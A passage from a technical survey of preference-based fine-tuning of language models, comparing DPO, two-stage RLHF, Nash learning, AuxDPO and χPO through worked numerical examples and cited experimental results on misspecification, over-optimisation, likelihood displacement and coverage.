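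In *Nash and Nemirovski walk into a bar*, a talk on Nash learning, Valko (2025) says that Bradley–Terry models are effective in some cases but miss features of human preferences such as intransitivity. In the cycle, for example, a reward model fitted to μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) scores C highest and B lowest, although labellers prefer B to C nine times out of ten. The scores reflect the dataset as much as the labellers' preferences, and a policy trained on them with a small β would almost always produce C.

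Switching to a preference model need not reduce performance when a reward does exist. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) extended Nash-MD to conversations of several turns. In an environment with an explicit reward, their algorithm performed as well as reinforcement learning on that reward. This result does not address whether using a preference model takes more computation.

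The choice between a fitted reward and Nash learning should depend on how labellers disagree. If their preferences are strongly transitive, a fitted reward ranks the responses correctly for any sampling distribution, and the extra comparisons in Nash learning add little. The argument for Nash learning is strongest when several groups want different things and the developer can't identify which group a user belongs to. Even then, if the preferences form a cycle in which each answer loses to another 90% of the time, the equilibrium is a random choice among those answers. If the prompt reveals which group is asking, a reward that depends on the prompt can serve each group better than any single compromise.

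## Optima when the model cannot represent the target policy

A tabular policy can always express π*, but a language model has a fixed number of parameters d and can express only a much smaller class of policies. Suppose π* lies outside that class, while labellers still follow the Bradley–Terry model and supply unlimited labels.

Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward finds the policy in the model class with the smallest KL(π‖π*). DPO instead minimises the mismatch between the policy's implied preference probabilities and the true ones on the labelled pairs. Both quantities are zero at π*, so the methods agree when the model can represent it. When it can't, they can give different policies because they measure closeness to π* differently.

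### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, start from the population loss. Only its KL term depends on the policy, so DPO minimises

Σ n(y,y′)·KL( σ(Δr) ‖ σ(Δr̂) )

over the implicit rewards r̂ that the policy class can express. Here n(y,y′) is the number of times labellers compared the pair.

We can picture the true reward as a point in a space with one coordinate for each response. The implicit rewards the policy class can express form a surface with at most d dimensions, and DPO projects the point onto that surface. If the point lies on the surface, the comparison counts for each pair don't affect the projection. Otherwise, changing the relative counts moves it, even with unlimited labels for every pair.

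Gopalan and colleagues consider the second situation typical because d is far smaller than the number of possible responses. This proves that some rewards lie off the surface, but it doesn't establish how far from the surface a realistic reward is.

### How DPO can make a policy worse

Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, which are the running example's rewards for B, C and A with 1 added to each. We can subtract the 1 and keep the names. The reference policy is now uniform, and the model has a single parameter θ:

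π(A) = 1/Z, π(B) = e^θ/Z, π(C) = e^(−θ)/Z, with Z = 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ)

The reference policy is θ = 0. A positive θ makes B more likely and C less likely, and a negative θ does the opposite. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are (0, βθ, −βθ). As θ varies, these rewards form a straight line that doesn't include the true rewards (0, 1, 2).

Each type of comparison, taken alone, would set βθ differently:

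- B against A has a true gap of 1 and an implicit gap of βθ, so it favours βθ = 1.
- C against B has a true gap of 1 and an implicit gap of −2βθ, so it favours βθ = −0.5.
- C against A has a true gap of 2 and an implicit gap of −βθ, so it favours βθ = −2.

DPO's solution is a compromise between these values. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero at θ = 0 shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction whenever n(B,A) exceeds 2·n(C,B) + 1.65·n(C,A). With five comparisons of each pair that includes C, the threshold is about 18 comparisons of B with A. Gopalan and colleagues use 50. At β = 1:

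| Policy | θ | (A, B, C) | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, 50 B–A pairs and 5 of each other | 0.40 | (0.316, 0.472, 0.212) | 0.896 | 0.844 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | (0.314, 0.205, 0.481) | 1.167 | 1.109 |
| Highest J in the class | −1.00 | (0.245, 0.091, 0.664) | 1.418 | 1.154 |
| π*, outside the class | – | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) | 1.575 | 1.309 |

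With the unequal counts, DPO makes B more than twice as likely as C, although labellers prefer C to B 73% of the time. Expected reward also falls below that of the reference policy. The model can learn that B beats A only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of C.

Two-stage RLHF can't lower expected reward in this way if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy belongs to the class and its KL penalty is zero, so the policy in the class with the highest J must have at least as high an expected reward as the reference policy.

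The calculation uses exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum, so neither small samples nor poor optimisation explains the failure. Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β, but here the implicit gaps are exactly linear in θ. DPO therefore sets βθ to 0.40 at every β, and a larger β reduces the damage without removing it.

They also conclude that good coverage doesn't guarantee a good result, since the uniform reference policy gives every response a probability of one third. That is correct, but the example also needs unequal pair counts. If the pairs were drawn from the uniform reference policy, their counts would be equal, and DPO would move in the right direction, though less than half as far as it should.

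### Two-stage RLHF near the reference policy

When β is large, the best policy stays close to π_ref, and we can approximate J. Let g(y) be ∇log π(y) at the reference policy, and let Δθ be the change in the parameters. To first order, the implicit reward of y is β·g(y)·Δθ. For one prompt, the objective is approximately

J ≈ E_ref[r(y)] + Δθ·E_ref[ r(y)·g(y) ] − (β/2)·Δθᵀ·F·Δθ

where F = E_ref[ g(y)·g(y)ᵀ ] is the Fisher information matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives

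Δθ = (1/β)·F⁻¹·E_ref[ r(y)·g(y) ]

which is one step along the natural policy gradient, with step size 1/β. The same formula gives the coefficients of a least-squares regression of r on g, weighted by π_ref. So two-stage RLHF also projects the reward onto the expressible implicit rewards, but its weights come from the reference policy, whereas DPO's come from the comparison counts.

In the example, g is (0, 1, −1) for A, B and C. This gives F = 2/3, E_ref[r·g] = −1/3 and βθ = −0.5. DPO with equal counts gives −0.43, and the remaining difference comes from the logistic function. If the reward gaps were tiny and the pairs came from π_ref, the two projections would coincide.

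The formula also shows which changes in the reward leave the solution unchanged. Adding any δ(y) with E_ref[ δ(y)·g(y) ] = 0 has no effect on Δθ. In a tabular class, only a constant for each prompt has this property. Here, any δ that is equal for B and C has it. The true rewards split accordingly:

(0, 1, 2) = −0.5·(0, 1, −1) + (0, 1.5, 1.5)

The first part determines the policy, and the second has no effect on two-stage RLHF. DPO must fit both parts with θ alone, so the counts can skew the policy it learns.

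### The AuxDPO remedy

AuxDPO, which Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives the loss somewhere else to put the invisible part. It adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset:

−log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) ) + λ·‖ average of δ(y)·g(y) ‖²

The second term penalises offsets that would change the RLHF solution. With unlimited data and an exact constraint, θ and δ together can fit every reward gap, and for large β the fitted θ approaches the one that maximises J.

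In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50 for both sets of counts, with J = 1.121 at β = 1. This value of J is higher than DPO's but below the maximum, because the local approximation isn't accurate at β = 1. Gopalan and colleagues say that AuxDPO preserves the correct order of the responses, but its policy here, (0.30, 0.19, 0.51), ranks A above B. No value of θ could rank C above B and B above A.

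They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam. One set of models was trained on UltraFeedback and the other on a separate part of MMLU-Pro. One baseline, DPOP, is a version of DPO that penalises lowering the probability of preferred responses.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
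| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

In further tests on smaller models, AuxDPO substantially outperformed DPO when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable. This fits the theory, since a smaller policy class should be further from the target policy. AuxDPO needs a gradient of the reference model for each response, and on the busiest GPUs it reserved about 81 GiB of memory, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

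I doubt that the theory fully accounts for these gains.

The constraint was meant for a setting with far more responses than parameters, but fine-tuning involves billions of parameters and only thousands of responses. The gradients g(y) are then probably linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation adds a term to keep the offsets from vanishing, so the trained offsets probably violate the constraint. The experiments also omit two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is supposed to imitate.

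### Four combinations of reward and policy class

Two-stage RLHF has a second model that can fall short, the reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods by whether each class is adequate, assuming unlimited data, exact optimisation and pairs drawn from π_ref:

| | Policy class contains π* | Policy class lacks π* |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains r** | Both reach π* | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
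| **Reward class lacks r** | DPO reaches π*; RLHF may not | Either can win |

To illustrate both one-sided cases, let A have reward 0 and B and C each have reward 1, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1.

**Only the policy class is inadequate.** Suppose the policy has the single parameter θ from the previous example. B and C pull θ equally in opposite directions, so DPO stays at the reference policy, where J = 0.667. The best policy in the class has θ near 10 or −10 and almost always generates B, or almost always C. It rarely generates A, which raises J to 0.890. As noted earlier, online DPO with the PILAF sampler can also fall short here.

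This comparison assumes that RLHF finds the global maximum. The exact policy gradient at θ = 0 is also zero, so RLHF would need sampling noise to leave the reference policy. AuxDPO wouldn't help, because its offsets absorb all of this reward.

**Only the reward class is inadequate.** In this case the policy is tabular, but the reward model must score A exactly halfway between B and C. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. RLHF then maximises only closeness to π_ref, so its policy stays at π_ref with J = 0.667, while DPO reaches π* with J = 0.959. This case is plausible when the reward model is smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

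**Both classes are inadequate.** If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, RLHF and offline DPO give the same result, but online DPO can do better. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 24 and 12, with β = 1 and θ between −2 and 2. With pairs from the uniform reference policy, DPO stops at θ = 0.76, where J = 15.6. Comparisons of C with A keep θ from rising further, because the model can only express C's advantage by lowering θ. In online data, these comparisons become rarer as θ rises, because the policy generates C less often. Online DPO therefore continues to θ = 2, which gives the best available policy, with J = 20.3.

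If one class is strictly larger than the other, the paper gives examples where RLHF does better and others where DPO does better, but some of them have little bearing on practice. In one, RLHF wins because its reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks B above C and so happens to break the tie. In another, DPO's advantage in J is only about 0.000005.

In practice, policies may fail to represent their targets more often than reward models of the same size. A reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a policy's token probabilities have to express the soft Q-function, which also depends on π_ref. In the two-token version of the running example, the Q-value of the first token v is 1.523. If the reference policy chose t after v with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, that Q-value would fall to 1.159, even with every response's reward unchanged.

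The experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), with a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. To weaken the policy, the researchers froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO won when only the reward model was weak or when both were. These results match the theory, but the weak reward model was also trained on a fixed dataset, while online DPO presumably got its labels from the true reward. Limited capacity may therefore explain only part of why RLHF did worse in those cases.

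### When a reward model needs less data

Even if both classes are adequate, one model may be easier to learn from a limited number of labels. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows this with a task in which each response has two tokens. A vector of d features describes the first token, whose reward is *sparse*, meaning that it depends on only k of those features, where k is much smaller than d. The policy's target for the first token is this reward plus the soft value of what may follow, and here that value depends on all d features.

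A reward model can exploit the sparsity with an ℓ₁ penalty, which drives most coefficients to zero. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants, the mean squared errors in the fitted reward gaps are:

- at most √( k·log d / n ) for the reward model
- at least d/n for DPO

These bounds favour the reward model only when the first is smaller than the second, that is, when n < d²/(k·log d). The theorem also requires n to be at least of order d. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the advantage therefore holds from roughly 1,000 to 14,500 comparisons. With more data, the bounds no longer show a difference between the methods. A reward model without the penalty also has an error of order d/n, so DPO isn't necessarily better there.

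The same paper bounds the resulting loss in J by (k·log d / n)^(1/4) for RLHF and d/n for DPO, apart from factors that depend on the data. With the same d and k, the RLHF bound is smaller only up to about 2,400 comparisons.

The result is also limited in scope. The proof fixes the second token's parameters at their true values, and its lower bound treats the dense part of DPO's target as unknown, even though the features determine it in this construction. A DPO learner could compute that part and penalise departures from it instead of from zero, which should give the same rate as the reward model. The separation therefore depends on the form of regularisation, and ordinary fine-tuning uses neither penalty.

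Still, the predicted pattern appeared in an experiment. The researchers trained GPT-2-large both as a reward model and with DPO on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either general quality or safety. The reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, especially with fewer comparisons.

### Why matched classes should make the methods equivalent

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why RLHF often works better than DPO even when its reward model has essentially the same architecture as the policy. RLHF should have no advantage if the reward model can express exactly the functions β·log(π/π_ref) for policies π in the policy class. Fitting the reward model to the labels is then the same optimisation problem as DPO, so the reward model learns the implicit reward of DPO's policy. The policy that maximises J for that reward is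 DPO's policy.

This argument holds for any dataset, however small or lopsided. In the example with 50 comparisons of B and A, a reward model confined to the same line would learn (0, 0.40, −0.40), and reinforcement learning would then set θ to 0.40. Two-stage RLHF avoids DPO's mistake only if its reward model can represent something that the policy can't. Swamy and colleagues define their reward class without π_ref, so their version of the theorem also requires the unrestricted optima to lie in the policy class.

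Information theory points the same way, because neither fitting a reward model nor sampling from the policy adds information about people's preferences.

The experiments nevertheless found a gap. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so that different losses couldn't explain the result. For the online runs, they fitted a reward model to the same human labels, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and trained on the best and worst according to the reward model. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

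| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

### Rival explanations

One possible explanation is that fresh samples make optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier without changing its solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training. The win rate rose by only about half a point for each model.

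Another possible explanation is that reward models benefit more from varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human dataset with a narrower one, consisting of the fine-tuned model's own summaries labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still raised the offline DPO model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

Offline DPO might also fail to keep the policy close to π_ref. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close it.

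Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with two kinds of implicit reward, one using only the policy's log-probabilities and the other using DPO's ratio of the policy to π_ref. The ordinary models were best at choosing among new samples, and the DPO rewards were worst. But the three kinds ranked in the same order on held-out pairs from the original dataset, so the difference is already present on familiar responses.

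These controls leave some differences between the online and offline data. The online labels always favour the summary with the higher reward-model score, whereas human labels are noisy, and the best and worst of 25 samples differ more than a typical pair. Both differences could make DPO move further from π_ref at the same β. The runs that start from the offline DPO model also use that model as the new reference, which weakens the regularisation towards the original reference.

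### The generation–verification hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they can represent complicated ones. The first stage of RLHF therefore finds a simple reward that fits the labels, and the second computes the optimal policy for that reward. Together, the stages search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class. The sparse-reward task has the same structure, with the ℓ₁ penalty in place of the network's bias towards simple functions.

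Their evidence that judging is simpler comes from *best-of-N sampling*, in which a policy generates N summaries and a reward model picks one. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave nearly the same results. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model didn't help either. Larger policies, however, produced better summaries.

The hypothesis predicts that online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than generating. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two such tests with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

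- **Two-word summaries.** Short responses require little planning, so the policy should be about as easy to learn as the reward. Online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- **Overlap with a hidden summary.** The researchers replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

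The results fit the prediction, but they could also have other explanations. A fixed dataset covers a much larger share of the possible two-word summaries than of the possible full-length ones, so online samples add less in the two-word test. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the reference summaries, so its labels are probably poor, and poor labels would make online training useless whether or not judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

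A large online advantage on a task where judging is as hard as generating would count against the hypothesis, as would no advantage on long tasks with simple success criteria, such as agent tasks, where Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to grow. A third test would vary the number of human labels. The gap between online and offline training should shrink as labels accumulate if it exists because the reward model learns from fewer examples, but it should remain, however many labels people provide, if the policy class can't express π*, as in the example from Gopalan and colleagues.

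## Optima when the preference data are fixed and limited

With unlimited labels, the share of labellers who prefer each response in a pair determines how far apart the implicit rewards of the two responses should be. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, and they leave out almost every response the model could write. The training loss can then keep improving, and the policy can even fit every label, while the quality of its responses falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

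### When one response wins every comparison

Suppose labellers in the running example compare C with A five times, and C wins every time. If the true probability that C beats A is 0.881, this happens 53% of the time. The DPO loss is −log σ(d), where d is the gap between the implicit rewards of C and A. The loss is 0.127 at the true gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it approaches zero only as d goes to infinity. It therefore has no minimiser, and training pushes A's probability towards zero whether β is 0.1 or 10.

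Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned of this overfitting, which IPO's finite target gap prevents. They also demonstrated the difference in a synthetic bandit experiment, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets IPO's target at 1 instead of ½, which has the same effect as halving β.

In practice, training ends while the gap is still finite. For a tabular policy under continuous-time gradient descent, a large gap grows by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training time.

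Two-stage RLHF behaves differently if the reward model's scores must lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy has at least as high an objective as π_ref under the fitted reward, so its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in fitted reward, which is at most 2R′. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this to show that

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

With R′ = 1, the five labels push C's score to 1 and A's to −1, a gap of 2. If the model scores B at 0, the policy for β = 1 is exactly π*.

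The difference comes from the bound on the reward, not from the second stage. An unbounded reward model would also exaggerate the gap without limit, and clipping DPO's implicit rewards would prevent DPO from doing so. Song and colleagues defend treating the two methods differently by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the original argument against DPO relies on unbounded rewards. Their objection holds if labellers would always agree, but a few labels can agree by chance even when the true gap is modest.

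### Responses that nobody compared

The loss on a pair depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of its two responses. Their combined probability can therefore fall, with the lost probability moving to responses outside the dataset.

For a numerical case, let the policy have one parameter θ, with π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(θ·φ(y)) and φ = (0, 1, 2) for A, B and C. Labellers compare only B with A, and B always wins. At β = 1:

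| θ | Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 |

B's probability rises briefly to 0.32, then falls, although B won every comparison. C gains nearly all the probability without appearing in the data. With the usual rewards this is a good outcome, since C is the best response and θ = 1 gives π*. But if C were a harmful answer with a reward of −5, the dataset, the losses and the probabilities would all be the same.

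A small step on this loss changes the log-probability of any response y in proportion to

( φ(y) − φ̄ )·( φ(y_w) − φ(y_l) )

where φ̄ is the average of φ under the current policy. For the preferred response this can be negative. It can't be negative for a tabular softmax policy, where the step raises only the preferred response's logit and lowers only the rejected one's. The effect therefore comes from shared parameters, which are also what lets a model generalise. Song and colleagues use a similar three-response example to argue that falling probabilities for both compared responses can be desirable, because the model may be extrapolating to a better answer.

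### Likelihood displacement in language models

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability while the loss improves. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The simplest experiments trained models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens with notable gains were variants such as "yes". IPO gave similar results, so a finite target gap doesn't prevent displacement.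 Similar results also appeared without prior supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning π_ref on preferred responses can't fully explain the displacement.

The formula above explains the "No" and "Never" case. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the token's *unembedding* vector and a hidden vector that summarises the context. If training adjusts the hidden vector, the unembeddings serve as φ. Suppose one coordinate measures agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Moving from "Never" towards "No" is a step in the positive direction, and "Yes" lies further in that direction.

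For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors along the preferred and rejected responses. Then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. When three models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen at five levels of the score, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement. Edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement. This test matters more than the proof because the theory treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable.

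In safety training, this effect made models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two responses to each unsafe prompt in a training set, then used DPO to teach it to refuse. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were already refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

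*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) argues that DPO lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the preferred one's. This holds when the rejected response is the less likely of the two, because the loss's derivative with respect to each probability is inversely proportional to that probability. However, the analysis treats the two probabilities as independent variables and is not supported by experiments.

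Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, identifies a "squeezing effect" when training lowers a response's probability. Lowering log π(l) for a token l raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, one gradient step of size 1 that lowers the third token's log-probability changes them to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses about half its probability even though the step didn't target it. DPO's push towards the preferred answer cancels this effect in the logits when each answer is one token, but in longer responses the pushes towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one act in different contexts once the texts diverge. Ren also describes a related effect in GRPO, "lazy likelihood displacement", and reports better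 mathematics scores for Qwen2.5 models after changing how training penalises some tokens in wrong answers.

### Which solution gradient descent approaches

When a policy can fit every label, the loss can approach zero along many directions. Suppose the dataset records B beating A, C beating B and C beating A, once each. The loss approaches zero as s grows whether the implicit rewards for A, B and C are s·(0, 1, 2) or s·(0, 1, 10), so the direction training takes depends on gradient descent.

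Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse this by replacing the log-probabilities with a linear approximation around the starting parameters. Each pair i then has a fixed vector

Φ_i = β·( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) )

and the gap in its implicit rewards is Φ_i·Δθ, where Δθ is the total change in the parameters. DPO becomes logistic regression on these vectors. If some Δθ makes every gap positive, a known theorem about logistic regression says that Δθ grows without bound while its direction approaches the *maximum-margin* direction, the unit vector u for which the smallest Φ_i·u is as large as possible.

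This happens because a pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−gap), which shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, called *support pairs*. With one logit per response, the maximum-margin direction in the example is (−1, 0, 1)/√2. The gaps for B over A and C over B are equal, and the gap for C over A is twice as large, so the C-over-A pair contributes nothing in the limit. Recording B's win over A fifty times wouldn't change the limiting direction, although such counts did change DPO's solution when the policy class couldn't fit every gap. β only rescales the vectors, so it doesn't change the direction either.

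Sasaki and Sato added up each pair's gradient weight while training on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top 10% of pairs held about 12% of the total weight after one epoch and 52% after three. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 11% to 44%. This fits the theory, but any logistic loss gives little weight to pairs the model has already fitted, so concentration alone doesn't show that the update is near the maximum-margin direction. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited training, and the linear approximation may fail before training gets close to that limit. A perfect fit would also be impossible if the same pair had two opposite labels.

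Maximising the margin on recorded pairs does not account for the quality of unrecorded responses. In the table above, the direction that separates B from A also leads to C.

### Coverage

To learn whether a policy is good, we need data on the responses it generates. *Coverage* measures this. When the data come from π_ref, one version is the average probability ratio

C(π) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

This is 1 for π_ref itself, 1.75 for π* in the running example, and 5 for a policy that always generates C. If π_ref gave C a probability of 0.002, the last figure would be 500. The number matters because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If a fitted reward has error e(y), then

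E_π[ |e(y)| ] ≤ √( C(π)·E_ref[ e(y)² ] )

A reward that is accurate on the data is therefore accurate for a well-covered policy but can be badly wrong for a poorly covered one.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs *global* coverage, which means a bound on the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over all policies and responses. Their counterexample includes a response D that π_ref never generates. Multiplying π*'s probabilities for all the other responses by exp(−e/β) makes every implicit reward on the data wrong by only e, but the leftover probability can go to D. With e = 0.1 and β = 0.1, D gets 63% of the probability, and the KL divergence from π_ref is infinite. DPO's loss doesn't change, because the gaps between the other responses' implicit rewards stay the same.

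Reinforcement learning penalises divergence on responses that the policy samples, so the penalty would apply to D. With a bounded reward, the policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from the reference policy, and coverage matters only for policies inside that region. If the mean squared reward error on the data is ε, the loss in J is of order C√ε for both methods. C is the largest ratio over all policies for DPO, but only over policies inside the KL region for RLHF.

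A "nearby" policy can still differ greatly from the reference policy. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy may multiply a response's probability by up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak for RLHF to succeed when the data cover only the target policy.

One practical remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. It needs no reward model, but its win rates remained below PPO's.

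### The chi-squared remedy

If C(π) controls the reward error, we can penalise it directly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[ ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )² ] = ½·( C(π) − 1 )

On its own, this penalty can make the optimal probability of some responses exactly zero, which prevents us from recovering the reward from the policy as DPO does. Keeping the KL penalty as well solves the problem. Write ρ(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). Maximising E[r] − β·χ² − β·KL and setting the derivative to zero gives

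r(y) = β·( ρ(y) + log ρ(y) ) + constant

The constant cancels within a pair, as before, so the resulting method, χPO, is DPO with ρ + log ρ in place of log ρ and with the implicit reward gap clipped. Clipping is still needed when labels are unanimous, because the loser's log ρ can go to minus infinity.

Under DPO, a reward advantage of R can multiply a response's probability by about exp(R/β). Under χPO, the factor is at most of order 1 + R/β. An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect. Most of π_ref's probability is on a baseline response and some worthless ones, and two rare responses have a probability of 0.05 each. The learner knows that one rare response is excellent and the other worthless, but not which. With ten pairs sampled from π_ref, there is a 12% chance that neither appears. Suppose the learner then guesses wrong. At β = 0.1:

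| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.723 |
| Rare, excellent | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| Rare, worthless | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.937 | 0.259 |
| Others | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | <0.001 | 0.016 |

The expected true reward is 0.30 for π_ref, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. DPO has lowered the probability of every response in its dataset, which is another case of displacement.

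A larger β would prevent DPO's failure here. At β = 0.6, its expected reward is 0.34, close to the 0.37 that χPO reaches at β = 0.15. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no β is adequate. Rashidinejad and Tian also object that the failure requires the policy to change the probabilities of responses that are absent from the data, which gradient training might not do.

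**The guarantee.** For n pairs, χPO's expected true reward falls short of any comparison policy π by at most a constant times

V·e^(2R)·√( C(π)·log(|Π|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here rewards lie between 0 and R, V bounds the implicit reward gaps, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels, pairs sampled from π_ref, and a class that contains the optimum of the combined objective. It also requires choosing β with knowledge of C(π). Without that knowledge, C(π) replaces its square root. The bound depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy alone, which theorists call *single-policy* coverage.

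The penalty works because it grows faster with C than the possible overestimate of the policy's reward. If the root-mean-square reward error on the data is ε, the overestimate can be about ε·√C, while the penalty subtracts about βC/2. The overestimate therefore exceeds the penalty by at most ε²/(2β), however large C is. A KL penalty does not give such a limit, because C can grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

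The result doesn't extend to arbitrary preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences don't come from a reward function, data covering only the best policy aren't enough for any algorithm, because the learner must also know how that policy performs against other policies.

They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. These are the win rates against a baseline:

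| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more forgiving of long training and a small β. Its best result is within noise of DPO's best, though, and the same β restrains the policy more under χPO. The experiment supports χPO as protection against bad settings more than as a way to get a better model.

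### Adding a supervised term

A simpler remedy is to add −α·E[log π(y)] to the DPO loss. If the average is over responses from π_ref, this term is a forward KL penalty. Many implementations average over the preferred responses instead.

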